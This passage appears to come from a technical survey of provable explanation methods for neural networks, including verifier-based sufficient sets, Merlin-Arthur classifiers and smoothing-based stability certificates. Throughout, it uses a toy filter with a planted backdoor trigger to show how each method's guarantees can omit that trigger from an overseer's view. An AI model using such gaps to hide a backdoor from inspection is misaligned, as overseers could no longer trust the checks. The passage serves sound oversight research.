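Such a search is also much harder. It asks whether there is a set S of at most B features such that for all z in the region, the prediction holds. A proposed solution to a problem in NP can be checked quickly, but checking a single S here takes a verifier call, which is itself an NP-hard problem. Problems of this "there is … such that for all …" form make up the class Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP, and finding the smallest sufficient explanation of a general neural network is Σ₂ᵖ-hard. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) explains that, under standard assumptions,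 no method can therefore find it with only polynomially many verifier calls. Trying every set is infeasible, since a digit image of 784 pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible sets.

Some methods instead start by collecting groups of features whose joint change can flip the prediction. On P the smallest such groups are {a, t} and {b, t}. A sufficient explanation must contain at least one feature from every group, and the smallest such set is {t}. Good solvers exist for finding this smallest set once the groups are known, but finding all the groups can take far too long, and Wu and colleagues decided against the approach for their images.

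### What the region leaves out

The filter rejects Q = (1, 0, 1, 0), and the result is the same whatever order the features are tested in. Freeing t allows t = 1, which leads to approval, so t stays. Freeing b allows a = b = 1, which also leads to approval, so b stays too, while a and c are removed. The only minimal sufficient explanation is therefore {b, t}, which includes the trigger feature even though the trigger is absent from Q. The verifier also returns an input that shows why t had to stay. If t is tested first, that input is (1, 0, 1, 1), a working example of the trigger.

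Absent features also matter in real networks. VeriX's explanation of a handwritten "2" includes black background pixels, because the classifier can rule out digits such as 0 and 3 only if those pixels are dark.

The region must include inputs with t = 1, as nuSHAP's sample must. If the region contains only ordinary traffic, in which t is always 0, then {b} is sufficient on Q, and the proof is valid but omits the trigger.

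A small box has the same effect. Suppose the four features were numbers between 0 and 1, and the filter counted a feature as present above 0.5. With ε = 0.1 no feature could cross the threshold, so the empty set would be a sufficient explanation of both P and Q. Wu and colleagues found this with a picture of a "0", where every pixel became irrelevant at ε = 1 per cent. The size of an explanation is very sensitive to ε. In an experiment by Bassan and colleagues on digits, raising ε from 0.007 to 0.012 increased the average explanation from 59 pixels to 219. A planted trigger such as a bright sticker changes its pixels by far more than these values of ε, so a proof over a small box around a clean image does not cover the same image with the trigger added.

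### Image classifiers: VeriX and merged neurons

Wu and colleagues' main experiments use a digit classifier with three fully connected layers, which is 92 per cent accurate, and a convolutional network that classifies ten kinds of German traffic sign with 94 per cent accuracy. The digit explanations include 181 of 784 pixels at ε = 5 per cent. The sign explanations include 357 of 1,024 pixels at ε = 0.5 per cent and take 854 seconds each.

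For comparison, Wu and colleagues ran Anchors, a successor to LIME that uses sampling to look for nearly sufficient image patches. It took 13 seconds and kept 495 pixels for a digit, and took 26 seconds and kept 558 pixels for a sign. They then pasted each Anchors explanation onto 1,000 other images from the same dataset. Only 37 of 100 digit explanations and 15 of 100 sign explanations preserved the prediction every time. They list VeriX at 100 per cent in the same comparison, which is misleading because VeriX's guarantee covers changes of at most ε, and a different background is a much larger change.

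For a fairer comparison, Bassan and colleagues tested the heuristic explanations within the same small box as their own. Explanations from Anchors were sufficient for 25 per cent of digits, 17 per cent of traffic signs and 3 per cent of images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. For SIS, another sampling method, the figures were 22, 6 and 0 per cent. So sampling often fails to find a sufficient set of features even when the allowed changes are tiny.

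Their own contribution reduces the computation the verifier needs. They merge neurons that behave alike and replace the merged neurons' contribution with an interval wide enough to contain it. The smaller network's output intervals always contain the original network's output, so a set of features sufficient for the smaller network is provably sufficient for the original.

A test that fails on the small network may still pass on the original, so the method runs the input that caused the failure through the original. If the prediction changes there too, the feature stays in the explanation. Otherwise the merging caused the failure, and the method splits some of the merged neurons and repeats the test. It starts with 10 per cent of the neurons and adds 10 percentage points at a time. Given enough time, it returns the same explanation that the plain algorithm would find if it tested the features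 in the same order.

| Images | ε | Pixels kept at the time limit, plain / merged | Time for a full run, plain / merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.01 | 409 / 204 (limit 100 s) | 208 s / 122 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 449 / 308 (limit 1,000 s) | 1,838 s / 1,181 s |
| Traffic signs | 0.01 | 502 / 231 (limit 10,000 s) | 23,504 s / 10,235 s |

The digit network has seven hidden layers of 200 neurons. The CIFAR-10 network is the largest, with roughly four million weights. It is so sensitive to perturbation that Bassan and colleagues had to shrink ε to a tenth. Even with merging, explaining one traffic sign image takes almost three hours.

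The speedup was greatest on a network that estimates an aircraft's position on the taxiway from a camera image. The method took 36 seconds, compared with a published VeriX time of 8,815 seconds for the same architecture.

VeriX can handle a larger network if its explanations don't have to be minimal. With an incomplete verifier, Wu and colleagues explained the predictions of a traffic-sign classifier with 106,416 ReLU neurons in about two and a half hours per image.

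### Additive models

The smallest explanation is within reach if the model has a simpler structure. A neural additive model gives each feature its own small network and adds up the results:

f(x) = β + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

It answers "yes" if the sum is at least zero. No feature's effect depends on any other, so one can work out separately how far each could pull the score down:

dᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ) − (the lowest value of fᵢ over the allowed range of feature i)

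A set S is sufficient for a "yes" exactly when the dᵢ of the features outside S add up to no more than f(x). To keep as few features as possible, one frees those with the smallest dᵢ first and stops when freeing the next would push the sum above f(x).

The toy filter has this form because it approves exactly when 2t + a + b − 2 ≥ 0. On P the score is 2, and freeing a feature can lower it by 0 for c, 1 each for a and b, and 2 for t. Freeing c, a and b uses up the slack of 2, so t must stay fixed. The method returns {t} whatever order the features are listed in.

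For real models, the exact drops take too much computation. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) uses a verifier to narrow the range of each drop until the features can be ranked, then finds the cutoff by binary search. After the ranking, the number of verifier calls on the whole model grows only with the logarithm of n. On breast cancer data, the explanations averaged 4.0 features and took 36 seconds, while remove-and-verify kept 16 to 17 features and took over ten minutes. On credit data, the sensitivity order came almost as close to the optimum (3.82 features against 3.76) but took three times as long. On the HELOC dataset of home-equity loans, the new method kept 5.6 features against the sensitivity order's 9.5, but took longer (318 seconds against 250).

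Additive models are often considered easy to interpret because one can plot each fᵢ. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* also tests replacing each verifier call with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. The sampled explanations were smaller and took seconds, but the verifier confirmed only 31 per cent of them on the credit data and 25 per cent on HELOC. The samples had missed narrow dips in the curves.

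An additive model cannot represent features that change each other's effects, which often makes it less accurate. Refaeli and colleagues allow components that depend on several features at once. They prove that the problem is then Σ₂ᵖ-hard again, even with a fixed limit on the number of features per component. They offer two ways around this hardness.

The first way is to use a stricter condition, strong sufficiency, which lets each component choose its own values for the free features. Suppose that two components share a free feature. When it is 0 they contribute −2 and 3, and when it is 1 they contribute 3 and −2. The real total is 1 either way, so the prediction doesn't change. But strong sufficiency also covers the impossible case in which the feature is 0 for the first component and 1 for the second. The total is then −4, so the set of named features fails the test. Every strongly sufficient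 explanation is also sufficient in the ordinary sense, but it may be larger than necessary. The second way is to train models whose components overlap so little that they fall into small separate groups. Each group can then be treated as a single component, and the result is the true smallest explanation.

With ε = 0.1, this second method gave the smallest explanations on average for all nine tabular datasets and was the fastest on seven. For German credit applications it kept 31 per cent of the features, compared with 55 and 66 per cent for two versions of remove-and-verify. Strong sufficiency was faster than both versions on eight datasets but gave the smallest explanations on only four. The models in these experiments combine features in pairs. Refaeli and colleagues also tried groups of up to four on one dataset, bike rentals, where accuracy rose from 91.6 to 93.0 per cent but the algorithm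 no longer reliably finished.

### Reusing work between queries

A run of remove-and-verify sends the verifier hundreds of nearly identical queries, and the verifier normally solves each one from scratch. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) store the combinations of on and off neurons that the verifier has found impossible. A combination that is impossible in one region is also impossible in any smaller region inside it.

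This suits explanations poorly, because freeing features makes the region larger. Stored results carry over only after a failed or timed-out test, when some features return to their fixed values. Only 70 of 1,000 traffic signs produced any results to reuse. For those, the average explanation shrank from 849 pixels to 844 within the time limit, although it shrank somewhat faster along the way. The headline speedup of 1.9 times comes from a different task, verifying a safety certificate for a spacecraft controller.

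The explanation sizes are more informative than the speedup. Elsaleh and colleagues avoid the problem of a small box by letting free pixels take any value, but their explanations then contain about four fifths of the picture, partly because of the time limit. Still, an overseer who wants a proof over a region wide enough to include unknown triggers should expect explanations that narrow the input down very little.

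### The distance to language models

All these networks are tiny by current standards. Large language models have hundreds of billions of weights or more, around a hundred thousand times as many as the CIFAR-10 network above. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* states that verification does not yet scale to state-of-the-art models. The additive methods reduce the number of queries, but this only helps if the verifier can answer a single query about the model. Transformers are also not additive models.

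Besides the problem of scale, someone has to define which changes to a text are allowed. Wu and colleagues describe two options from earlier work on language: replacing each word with one of its nearest neighbours, or slightly changing its numerical representation. Neither would cover a code phrase that shares nothing with the original words. Someone also has to define what counts as the same output when the output is a paragraph. Some researchers avoid the verifier by settling for sufficiency with high probability, which requires only running the model.

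### Circuits with the same guarantees

Verifiers can also prove things about the inside of a network. A circuit is a subset of a network's neurons or filters that is supposed to account for a certain behaviour. To test a circuit, researchers replace the activations of everything outside it with other values, which is called patching, and compare the output with the full network's. They usually test a sample of inputs and use zeros or averages as the replacement values. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) replace the sample with three kinds of proof.

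Input robustness means that, with fixed replacement values, the circuit's output stays within δ of the full network's for every input in a region. Patching robustness keeps the input fixed and lets the replacement values be any activations the network could produce on inputs from a region. To prove either property, Hadad and colleagues join a copy of the circuit to the full network and have the verifier bound the difference between the two outputs.

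The third guarantee is minimality, which is harder to guarantee for circuits than for features. Hadad and colleagues give the example of a network that outputs the exclusive-or of several components. One component computes the right answer alone, and two others are identical and cancel out. Removing only one of the identical components breaks the circuit, but removing both does not, so a search that removes one component at a time would stop too early.

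This cannot happen with sufficient sets of features, because a sufficient set stays sufficient when a feature is added. Hadad and colleagues prove the same for circuits when the circuit is robust to both inputs and patching, the patching region includes the input region, and any mixture of possible activations also counts as possible. A single pass of remove-and-verify then yields a subset-minimal circuit.

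They tested the method on small vision networks. The components were individual neurons for digits and whole convolutional filters for the other datasets. Circuits found by sampling remained valid across the whole input region in 46.5 per cent of cases on CIFAR-10, 27.6 per cent on traffic signs, 19.2 per cent on digits and 9.5 per cent on the taxiway images. The proved circuits are valid in every case by construction and are slightly larger, with 19.2 components instead of 16.5 on CIFAR-10 and 29.6 instead of 28.9 on traffic signs. For patching, circuits found with zeros or averages remained valid in 33 to 63 per cent of cases, and the proved ones were about the same size.

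The proofs are again slow. Sampling finds a circuit in under a second, while proving input robustness took from 3 minutes on the taxiway images to 50 minutes on CIFAR-10, and proving patching robustness on CIFAR-10 took an hour and a half.

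## Sufficiency with high probability, and features chosen by an opponent

A verifier's proof fails if a single allowed input changes the prediction, so proved explanations tend to be large. Tolerating a few exceptions makes them smaller. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose model approves a loan. Guaranteeing the approval might take six conditions, on income, debt, employment, citizenship, account age and credit history. The conditions on income and debt alone might be enough for 98 per cent of the applicants who meet them.

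### From all inputs to most

Let D be a probability distribution over inputs. A set S of features is sufficient for the prediction on x with probability τ if

P(f(z) = f(x) | z agrees with x on S) ≥ τ, with z drawn from D

Setting τ = 1 gives back the worst-case definition, as *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) notes, at least for inputs that D can produce.

On the toy filter's input Q = (1, 0, 1, 0), the verifier needed both b and t to guarantee the rejection. Suppose that a, b and c are each 1 with probability 0.5, and that t is 1 with probability 0.001. With b fixed at 0, the filter approves only when t = 1, so {b} preserves the rejection with probability 0.999. If the threshold is 0.99, {b} is the smallest set that passes, and the explanation omits the trigger t because it is rare. If t were 1 with probability 0.5, {b} would preserve the rejection with probability only 0.5, and the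 explanation would have to include t.

Raising the threshold above 0.999 would bring t back into the explanation, but an overseer doesn't know in advance how rare a trigger is. Higher thresholds also need more evidence. By a sampling bound that Jin and colleagues also use for the stability rate, supporting a claim of 0.9999 with 95 per cent confidence takes about 30,000 model runs without an exception. The problem only affects inputs without the trigger. On (0, 0, 0, 1), which the filter approves only because of the trigger, no set without t comes close to 0.99.

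### Choosing the distribution

Koriche and colleagues let the user set the distribution with a single number, σ:

D(z) ∝ exp(−σ · number of features on which z differs from x)

At σ = 0 all inputs are equally likely, and as σ grows, probability concentrates on inputs close to x. Each yes/no feature changes with probability 1/(1 + e^σ), which falls below 1 per cent once σ exceeds 4.6. For σ above 4.6, {b} passes the 0.99 threshold on Q however common the trigger is in practice.

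For photographs, someone has to model what the picture could look like outside the selected region. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways this goes wrong. One is that filling the rest with random noise can create evidence that wasn't there. For example, if a cat-shaped region of a plain black picture is selected and surrounded with noise, a classifier detects a cat.

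A generative model fills in the remaining features more realistically, but it can hide a fault. Suppose a classifier recognises ships only by the water around them. Given just the ship, the generator paints the water back in, because ships in its training data are always on water. The classifier then outputs "ship", so the ship looks sufficient even though the classifier ignores it. An overseer would miss the false associations that the classifier and the generator both learned from the same data.

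In some settings one input can contain another, as a long prompt can contain a shorter one. Even an explanation that names the whole input x may then be insufficient, because other inputs that contain x can get a different prediction. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) proves that if a share c of all inputs contain x, and a share m of those get the same prediction as x, no explanation of x can be sufficient with a probability above 1 − c(1 − m).

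### Sampling methods and their guarantees

Finding the smallest set is still hard after the relaxation. For neural networks it is NP^PP-hard, because it combines a search over sets with a count of the inputs that keep the prediction. Even approximating the smallest size within a useful factor is NP-hard. Adding a feature can also lower the probability of keeping the prediction, so a single pass of remove-and-verify no longer guarantees a minimal result. For example, if all sixteen inputs of the toy filter are equally likely, it rejects 3/8 of them but only 1/4 of those with a = 1, so the empty set is a better explanation of Q than {a}.

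Checking one candidate set is much easier. It requires drawing inputs that share the named features, running the model and counting how often the prediction stays the same. Anchors (2018), an early method of this kind, grows several promising sets at once, one feature at a time, until the estimated probability for one of them passes the user's threshold. The set of all features always passes, so the hard part is finding a short one, and Koriche and colleagues point out that Anchors doesn't guarantee a short set.

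Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, give an algorithm that learns a decision tree to imitate the model, then names the features tested on the path x follows through the tree. All inputs that agree with x on those features get the same answer from the tree. If the tree rarely disagrees with the model, most of those inputs get the same answer from the model too.

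This guarantee holds for most inputs x drawn uniformly at random, but not for every one. A trigger that needs ten yes/no features at once occurs in fewer than one uniform input per thousand, so a tree can ignore it and still agree with the model 99.9 per cent of the time. The tree's explanations would then be wrong on the inputs that contain the trigger. Wäldchen and colleagues add that the bound on an explanation's size grows so fast with the number of features that, for images of reasonable size, an explanation could cover the whole image and still satisfy the bound.

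Koriche and colleagues' own guarantee holds for every individual input. They explain a prediction by a weighted sum of at most k features, which must equal the model's output at x. A loan rate of 8 per cent might break down into −3 points for low debt and +11 for a short credit history. The fidelity error measures how badly the sum predicts the model on inputs drawn from D, and the relevance error measures how far the model's output varies among inputs with the same sum as x. They prove that

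relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))ᵏ · fidelity error

With seven features, the factor is 128 at σ = 0 and about 2.4 at σ = 2. The bound is therefore informative mainly when D stays close to x, where rare combinations of changes matter little.

Other recent work looks for PAC-sufficient sets. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct": with confidence 1 − δ, the set preserves the prediction on at least a share 1 − ε of the inputs. Afifi (2026), in *Constraint-Anchored Attribution*, applies this to a neural network that plans delivery routes for 50 customers. The method ranks the customers by an attribution score and tests the top one, the top two and so on, up to 25. Each test takes slightly altered copies of the problem, blanks all customers outside the set and counts how often the network still picks the same action. Up to 25 tests raise the risk of a lucky pass, so the number of copies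 per test has to be

M ≥ ln(2 · 25/δ) / (2ε²)

which is 70 for ε = δ = 0.2. The search succeeded on 40 of 64 decisions, with an average of five customers and a median of two. Most failures were near ties between two actions.

The guarantee is weaker than it looks. The method accepts a set when the measured rate exceeds 0.8, but with 70 copies the margin of error is 0.2, so the true rate may be as low as 0.6. The method also tests only one replacement for the other customers, which is blanking them.

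### Why a classifier needs an opponent

Wäldchen and colleagues avoid modelling the distribution by building a different kind of classifier, which decides from a few selected features. Two error rates measured on ordinary test data give a lower bound on how informative those features are.

Earlier systems of this kind had two networks, one that selects part of the input and one that classifies from that part alone. High accuracy does not prove that the selected parts are informative, because the two networks are trained together and can learn a code. Suppose the inputs are photographs of boats and islands, with sea and sky equally common in both classes. The selector could show a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island. The classifier would then always be right, even though the patches are connected to the classes only through the code.

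A Merlin-Arthur classifier adds a second selector to break such codes. The first selector, Merlin, picks features from the input that lead the classifier, Arthur, to the true class. The second, Morgana, picks features that lead Arthur to the wrong one. Arthur has no information about which selector sent the features and may answer "don't know".

In the example, Morgana takes a patch of sky from a photograph of a boat, and Arthur answers "island". Arthur can avoid such errors only by answering "don't know" to both sea and sky. Merlin then can't use the code either and has to show the boat itself. Morgana can attack any code that uses features common to both classes, because she can find the same features in inputs of the other class, which she can't do when a feature occurs in only one class.

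Wäldchen and colleagues tested this on census records. They trained the classifier, Arthur, to accept only men, allowed Merlin to send one column per record and penalised Merlin for sending "sex". Without Morgana, Merlin sent "education" for men and "working hours" for women. Every record has both columns, so Arthur could still tell men from women by which column Merlin sent. When they trained Arthur to resist Morgana as well, Merlin went back to sending "sex" despite the penalty. A higher penalty made Merlin hide "sex" again, but accuracy then fell to 45 per cent, about the level of guessing.

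The data for this experiment excluded "relationship" and "marital status", which correlate strongly with sex. If those columns were included, Merlin could use them to signal sex, because Morgana rules out arbitrary codes but not real proxies.

Arthur also has to judge each selector's features separately. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed, Arthur would see both selectors' features at once. Wäldchen and colleagues construct a dataset in which each feature is equally common in both classes, but two features together identify the input. Arthur can then classify every input correctly even though no single feature indicates the class.

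### Completeness, soundness and the bound

Completeness is the rate at which Arthur gives the right class from Merlin's features. Soundness is the rate at which Arthur avoids naming the wrong class from Morgana's features, either by answering correctly or by saying "don't know". Let ε_c and ε_s be the corresponding error rates, each measured on the class where it is higher.

The theorems use them to limit the entropy of the class given Merlin's features, which is the uncertainty about the class that remains after seeing those features. It is 1 bit when two classes are equally likely and 0 when the class is certain. The first theorem assumes a Morgana that always finds a misleading feature if there is one. Let ε be the share of inputs on which Merlin fails or Morgana succeeds when Arthur is the best possible. Then the entropy is zero on some subset containing at least 1 − ε of the data.

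An invented dataset shows why the theorem covers only a subset. The first class has six pictures with one fish each and one picture with six fruits. The second has six pictures with one fruit each and one picture with all six fish. Merlin shows a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second. This strategy fails only on the two six-object pictures, a seventh of the data. But each fish appears once in each class, so seeing it gives no information about the class. If the two six-object pictures are removed, every fish and every fruit identifies its class.

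The second theorem covers the whole dataset and allows all three players to make mistakes. It concerns precision, the probability that a random input containing Merlin's selected features has the same class as the input they came from:

precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κε_s/α) / (1 − ε_c + κε_s/(αB))

entropy ≤ H(precision), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

B is the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller. κ measures how much more a group of features can be concentrated in a few inputs of one class than in the other, and equals 6 in the fish example. α compares Morgana's success rate with Merlin's on inputs that contain a feature Merlin could use.

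If the two classes are equally common, κ = α = 1 and both error rates are 10 per cent, then precision is at least 0.8 and the entropy is at most 0.72 bits. The features therefore provably carry at least 0.28 of the 1 bit needed to identify the class. With κ = 6, the same error rates guarantee a precision of only 0.5, which doesn't ensure that the features carry any information about the class.

The guarantee therefore depends on κ and α, and Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2025) state in *Neural Concept Verifier* that neither can in general be estimated from data. Wäldchen and colleagues prove only that κ is at most the number of possible features per input, which is extremely large if any set of pixels counts as a feature. They conjecture that exploiting a large κ would be computationally hard for Merlin. For α, they argue that Morgana should do about as well as Merlin if both use equally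 strong algorithms. On small tables Morgana can try every selection of columns, since there are only 3,432 ways to choose seven columns from 14. The theorems also assume that there are exactly two classes and that the input fully determines the class.

Arthur can score well and still have a rare trigger. Suppose Arthur behaves like the toy filter, the true class is "approve" only for requests that pass both checks, and t = 1 in one test input per thousand. Merlin never needs t, so ε_c = 0. Morgana succeeds only on requests that fail a check and contain the trigger, so ε_s = 0.001. With κ and α near 1, the guaranteed precision is about 0.999.

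But Morgana searches for the worst feature in each input instead of averaging over inputs. If even one failing request in the test data contains the trigger, a competent Morgana will select it, and an overseer who reads Morgana's successes will see it. Morgana can't reveal a trigger that appears in no test input, because selectors can pick only features that are present.

### From digits to photographs

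Wäldchen and colleagues checked the bound on two pairs of handwritten digits, 2 against 4 and 6 against 9. These images are simple enough that the same group of pixels recurs in several of them, so precision can be measured. One group that Merlin picked from a "4" occurred in 13 images, all of them fours. The bound was always below the measured precision, as it should be if κ and α are moderate. It was close to the measured precision for large selections but dropped sharply for very small ones, partly because Arthur tended to stop recognizing one of the two classes.

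Pixels work badly as features on harder images. Turan and colleagues measured a completeness of 15 per cent on CIFAR-100 and 35 per cent on ImageNet, while an ordinary network's accuracy was 81 and 76 per cent. Soundness was at least 96 per cent, but that means little by itself because an Arthur that always answered "don't know" would score 100 per cent.

Their remedy is to let Merlin and Morgana select concepts instead of pixels. A pretrained model scores each picture against a fixed vocabulary of concepts, and each selector picks 32 of them. Completeness rose to 83 per cent on CIFAR-100 and 67 per cent on ImageNet, with soundness above 99.9 per cent on both. They don't compute the information bound in these experiments, and the overseer has to trust the model that produces the concepts.

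They also tested shortcuts, using artificial scenes in which an irrelevant attribute, such as the colour grey, went with one class throughout the training data. On the version with three classes, the Merlin-Arthur model reached 94.2 per cent on test images without the shortcut, compared with 95.0 per cent for a comparable model trained without Morgana. With 105 shortcut-free images in the training and validation data, the Merlin-Arthur model reached 97.1 per cent and the other model 94.8. Morgana needs at least a few inputs in which the shortcut does not go with the class.

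### Language models that answer from documents

*Bounding Hallucinations* (Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues, 2025) applies the game to language models that answer questions from retrieved documents. Arthur is the language model. Merlin and Morgana each hide 60 per cent of the document. Merlin tries to keep the evidence for the correct answer, while Morgana tries to make Arthur give a wrong one. Training rewards Arthur for answering correctly on the full document and on Merlin's version, and for either answering correctly or refusing to answer on Morgana's.

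They trained three models with one to four billion weights. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several passages, the smallest model's soundness was 35 per cent before training, 26 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning and 90 per cent after Merlin-Arthur training. The same model's accuracy on full documents was 80 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning and 83 per cent after Merlin-Arthur training. On TriviaQA, Merlin-Arthur training gave none of the three models better soundness than ordinary fine-tuning did.

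The certified amount of information is less convincing than the error rates. Deiseroth and colleagues assume that κ and α are about 1. They also treat "the correct answer" and "any other answer" as the two classes, although the theorem concerns inputs that belong to two classes. On TriviaQA, the smallest model had the same completeness and soundness after both kinds of training, but its certified information rose from 0.03 to 0.29.

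Morgana's search is also limited because it scores each sentence or word by the effect of hiding it alone, then hides the highest-scoring ones together. If two sentences each support the answer, hiding either one changes little, so both may score low, like the features of the toy filter's input P.

Parcalabescu's later account, also titled *Bounding Hallucinations*, extends the results to a model with 32 billion weights and reports a test on German planning law. The case file didn't settle 22 of the test's 100 questions. A model with 30 billion weights recognised 20 of these after Merlin-Arthur training and 11 after standard training on the same data. Claude Opus 4.8 recognised 16 and the newer Opus 5 recognised 6. Each system answered each question once.

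A weak Morgana can make the certificate too optimistic, although Parcalabescu writes that the only effect is more pessimism. The certificate does become more pessimistic when Morgana fails to remove the evidence, because the later work's stricter definition of soundness counts even a correct answer against Arthur if Morgana prepared the document. But if Morgana overlooks a passage that would have misled Arthur, Arthur passes a test that a stronger opponent would have made it fail, and the certificate is too optimistic.

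## Proving that adding features does not change the prediction

Calling a few features sufficient with high probability requires deciding which values the other features might take. Stability guarantees avoid that decision by giving every unselected feature the same fixed value, usually zero. The only thing that varies is how many of the input's own features the model receives in addition to the selected ones.

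*Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) illustrates the problem with a photograph of a goldfish. A Vision Transformer, an image classifier that processes a picture as a sequence of patches, labels the full photograph "goldfish" with 98.7 per cent confidence. Its confidence is still 95.9 per cent when it is given only the quarter of the picture that SHAP scores highest. Adding one more patch of the photograph to that quarter changes the label to "axolotl". On a chest X-ray, one extra patch raised another network's pneumonia score from 29.6 to 50.1 per cent, although the score on the full image was 25.5 per cent.

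### Consistency, stability and the stability rate

Let α be a mask that selects k of the n features of an input x. Xue and colleagues define four properties:

- The mask is consistent if the model predicts the same class on x ⊙ α as on x.
- It is incrementally stable with radius r if adding any set of up to r further features never changes the prediction on x ⊙ α.
- It is decrementally stable with radius r if one can take any set of up to r unselected features away from the full input and always get the same prediction as on x ⊙ α.
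- It is stable, without a radius, if adding any number of further features never changes the prediction.

Checking stability directly takes 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ model runs for an explanation that selects k of n features, so two weaker versions check only masks within a given radius, measured in features. Incremental stability covers masks that add features to the explanation, up to the radius. Decremental stability covers masks that leave unselected features out of the full input, up to the radius. If both radii are at least half the number of unselected features, the two versions together cover every mask that contains the explanation, so the explanation is stable. A mask that selects every feature is trivially stable.

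Jin and colleagues use the name hard stability for incremental stability. Write Δᵣ(α) for the set of masks that contain α and at most r further features. The stability rate is the share of them that give the same prediction as α:

τᵣ = P(f(x ⊙ α′) = f(x ⊙ α)), with α′ drawn uniformly from Δᵣ(α)

Stability is relative to the prediction on the masked input, not the prediction on x, so a mask can be stable even when the two predictions differ. The toy filter approves P = (1, 1, 1, 1), but the mask {c} turns P into (0, 0, 1, 0), which the filter rejects. There are four ways to add at most one feature to {c}: nothing, a, b or t. Only t overturns the rejection, so the stability rate at radius 1 is 75 per cent. The mask {a} also produces a rejection, but both b and t overturn it, so its rate is 50 per cent. The mask {c} therefore gets the higher rate even though the filter ignores c. A stability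 rate means little until you have checked that the mask is consistent, which takes two model runs.

### Stable explanations that omit the trigger

On P, the mask {a, b} is consistent and fully stable. It turns P into (1, 1, 0, 0), which the filter approves, and adding c, t or both does not change the decision. The mask {t} is also fully stable. An overseer who received {a, b} with a proof of stability would have a correct proof but would not learn of the trigger from it, as with the verifier's proof that {a, b} is sufficient.

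The result is worse for the input Q = (1, 0, 1, 0). The filter rejects Q and every masked version of it, because masking can only turn ones into zeros. The empty mask is therefore consistent and fully stable on Q, so an explanation containing no features counts as sufficient for the rejection. The verifier had returned {b, t} for Q because its region included inputs with t = 1, which masking Q with zeros never produces.

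If masked features were replaced with ones, the empty mask would turn Q into (1, 1, 1, 1), which the filter approves, and {b, t} would be the smallest consistent mask. But an overseer would have to know in advance that 1 activates the trigger, and no single replacement value activates an unknown trigger phrase in a text.

### Multiplicative Smoothing

For a real network, one extra feature can change the scores by any amount, so nothing short of trying all the additions proves hard stability. Multiplicative Smoothing, or MuS, replaces the network with a smoothed model for which a proof is easy. Given a network h with class scores between 0 and 1, it averages the scores over randomly masked copies of the input that keep each feature with probability λ:

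f̃(x) = E[h(x ⊙ s)], where each sᵢ is 1 with probability λ and 0 otherwise

Changing one feature affects a share λ of the copies, so it moves the average score of any class by at most λ. Mathematicians call a function with this bound λ-Lipschitz.

An added feature can lower the leading class by λ and raise the runner-up by λ. The prediction on x ⊙ α therefore survives as long as the number of additions stays below

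r = (highest score − second-highest score) / (2λ)

with both scores taken from the smoothed model on x ⊙ α. The same formula with the scores on the full input gives the decremental radius. Neither result depends on how anyone chose the mask, so a random selection of patches can earn a certificate as well as one from SHAP.

The formula also limits what the method can prove. Two scores between 0 and 1 differ by at most 1, so the radius cannot exceed 1/(2λ), and it reaches that limit only if the smoothed model gives the leading class the full score of 1. The limit is one feature at λ = 1/2, two at λ = 1/4 and four at λ = 1/8. Xue and colleagues divide each image into 64 patches and select 16 of them. At λ = 1/8 the network then has to classify the selected part from about two of those 16 patches at a time. Larger patches make each unit of radius cover more of the image, but they make the explanation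 coarser.

Gaussian noise, the usual choice for smoothing, doesn't work here. Adding noise to a mask gives the unselected features small nonzero weights, so some of their information leaks into the copies.

Computing an exact average over independent random masks would take 2ⁿ model runs. The proof doesn't need independence, so Xue and colleagues use one random number u for all the features in each masked copy of the input. Each feature i has a fixed offset vᵢ, and the copy keeps the feature if vᵢ + u, wrapped around at 1, is at most λ. With offsets in steps of 1/64, there are only 64 different masks, and each feature is kept in exactly a fraction λ of them. Running the network on all 64 gives the exact average, so the certificate has no sampling error.

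### What the certificates cover and what they cost

A MuS certificate applies to f̃, and the toy filter shows how different f̃ can be from the original. On P, with independent masks, the smoothed filter's approval score is the probability that a random mask keeps t or keeps both a and b:

λ + (1 − λ)λ²

This is 0.625 at λ = 1/2 and 0.297 at λ = 1/4, so the smoothed filter still approves P at λ = 1/2 but rejects it at λ = 1/4. An overseer could collect valid certificates for the λ = 1/4 filter and learn nothing about the approvals that the trigger causes in the original. At λ = 1/2, the smoothed filter's score on {a, b} is only 0.25, so an explanation that is fully stable for the original isn't even consistent for the smoothed version.

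In Xue and colleagues' experiments, the certified model also has different weights from the original network. They fine-tuned each network for five epochs on randomly masked inputs, separately for each λ, to adapt it to missing features.

The certified radii were small. On their blog, DebugML, the researchers report a test on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, using a Vision Transformer with λ = 1/8 and masks that kept the features with the top quarter of SHAP scores. About 20 per cent of the photographs had a mask that was consistent and incrementally stable with a radius of at least 1 per cent of the image, which is roughly one patch (1.6 per cent). Decremental radii were larger, because the model is more confident when it receives most of the picture.

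Xue and colleagues also used a standard attack on 250 images to search for additions that change the prediction. Often the search found none until the additions covered up to half of the picture. They conclude that their certificates are quite conservative, which is plausible given the cap of 1/(2λ). But a failed search does not prove that no such additions exist, so the true radii lie somewhere between the certified radii and the sizes at which the search first succeeded.

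Smoothing also reduces accuracy. An early draft by Jin and colleagues gives figures for 1,000 ImageNet photographs and for a dataset of tweets that each express one of four emotions. They classified the tweets with RoBERTa, a language model.

| Probability λ of keeping a feature | Largest radius MuS can certify | Accuracy of the Vision Transformer | Accuracy of RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no smoothing) | 0 | 89.3% | 83.4% |
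| 0.5 | 1 | 80.9% | 72.7% |
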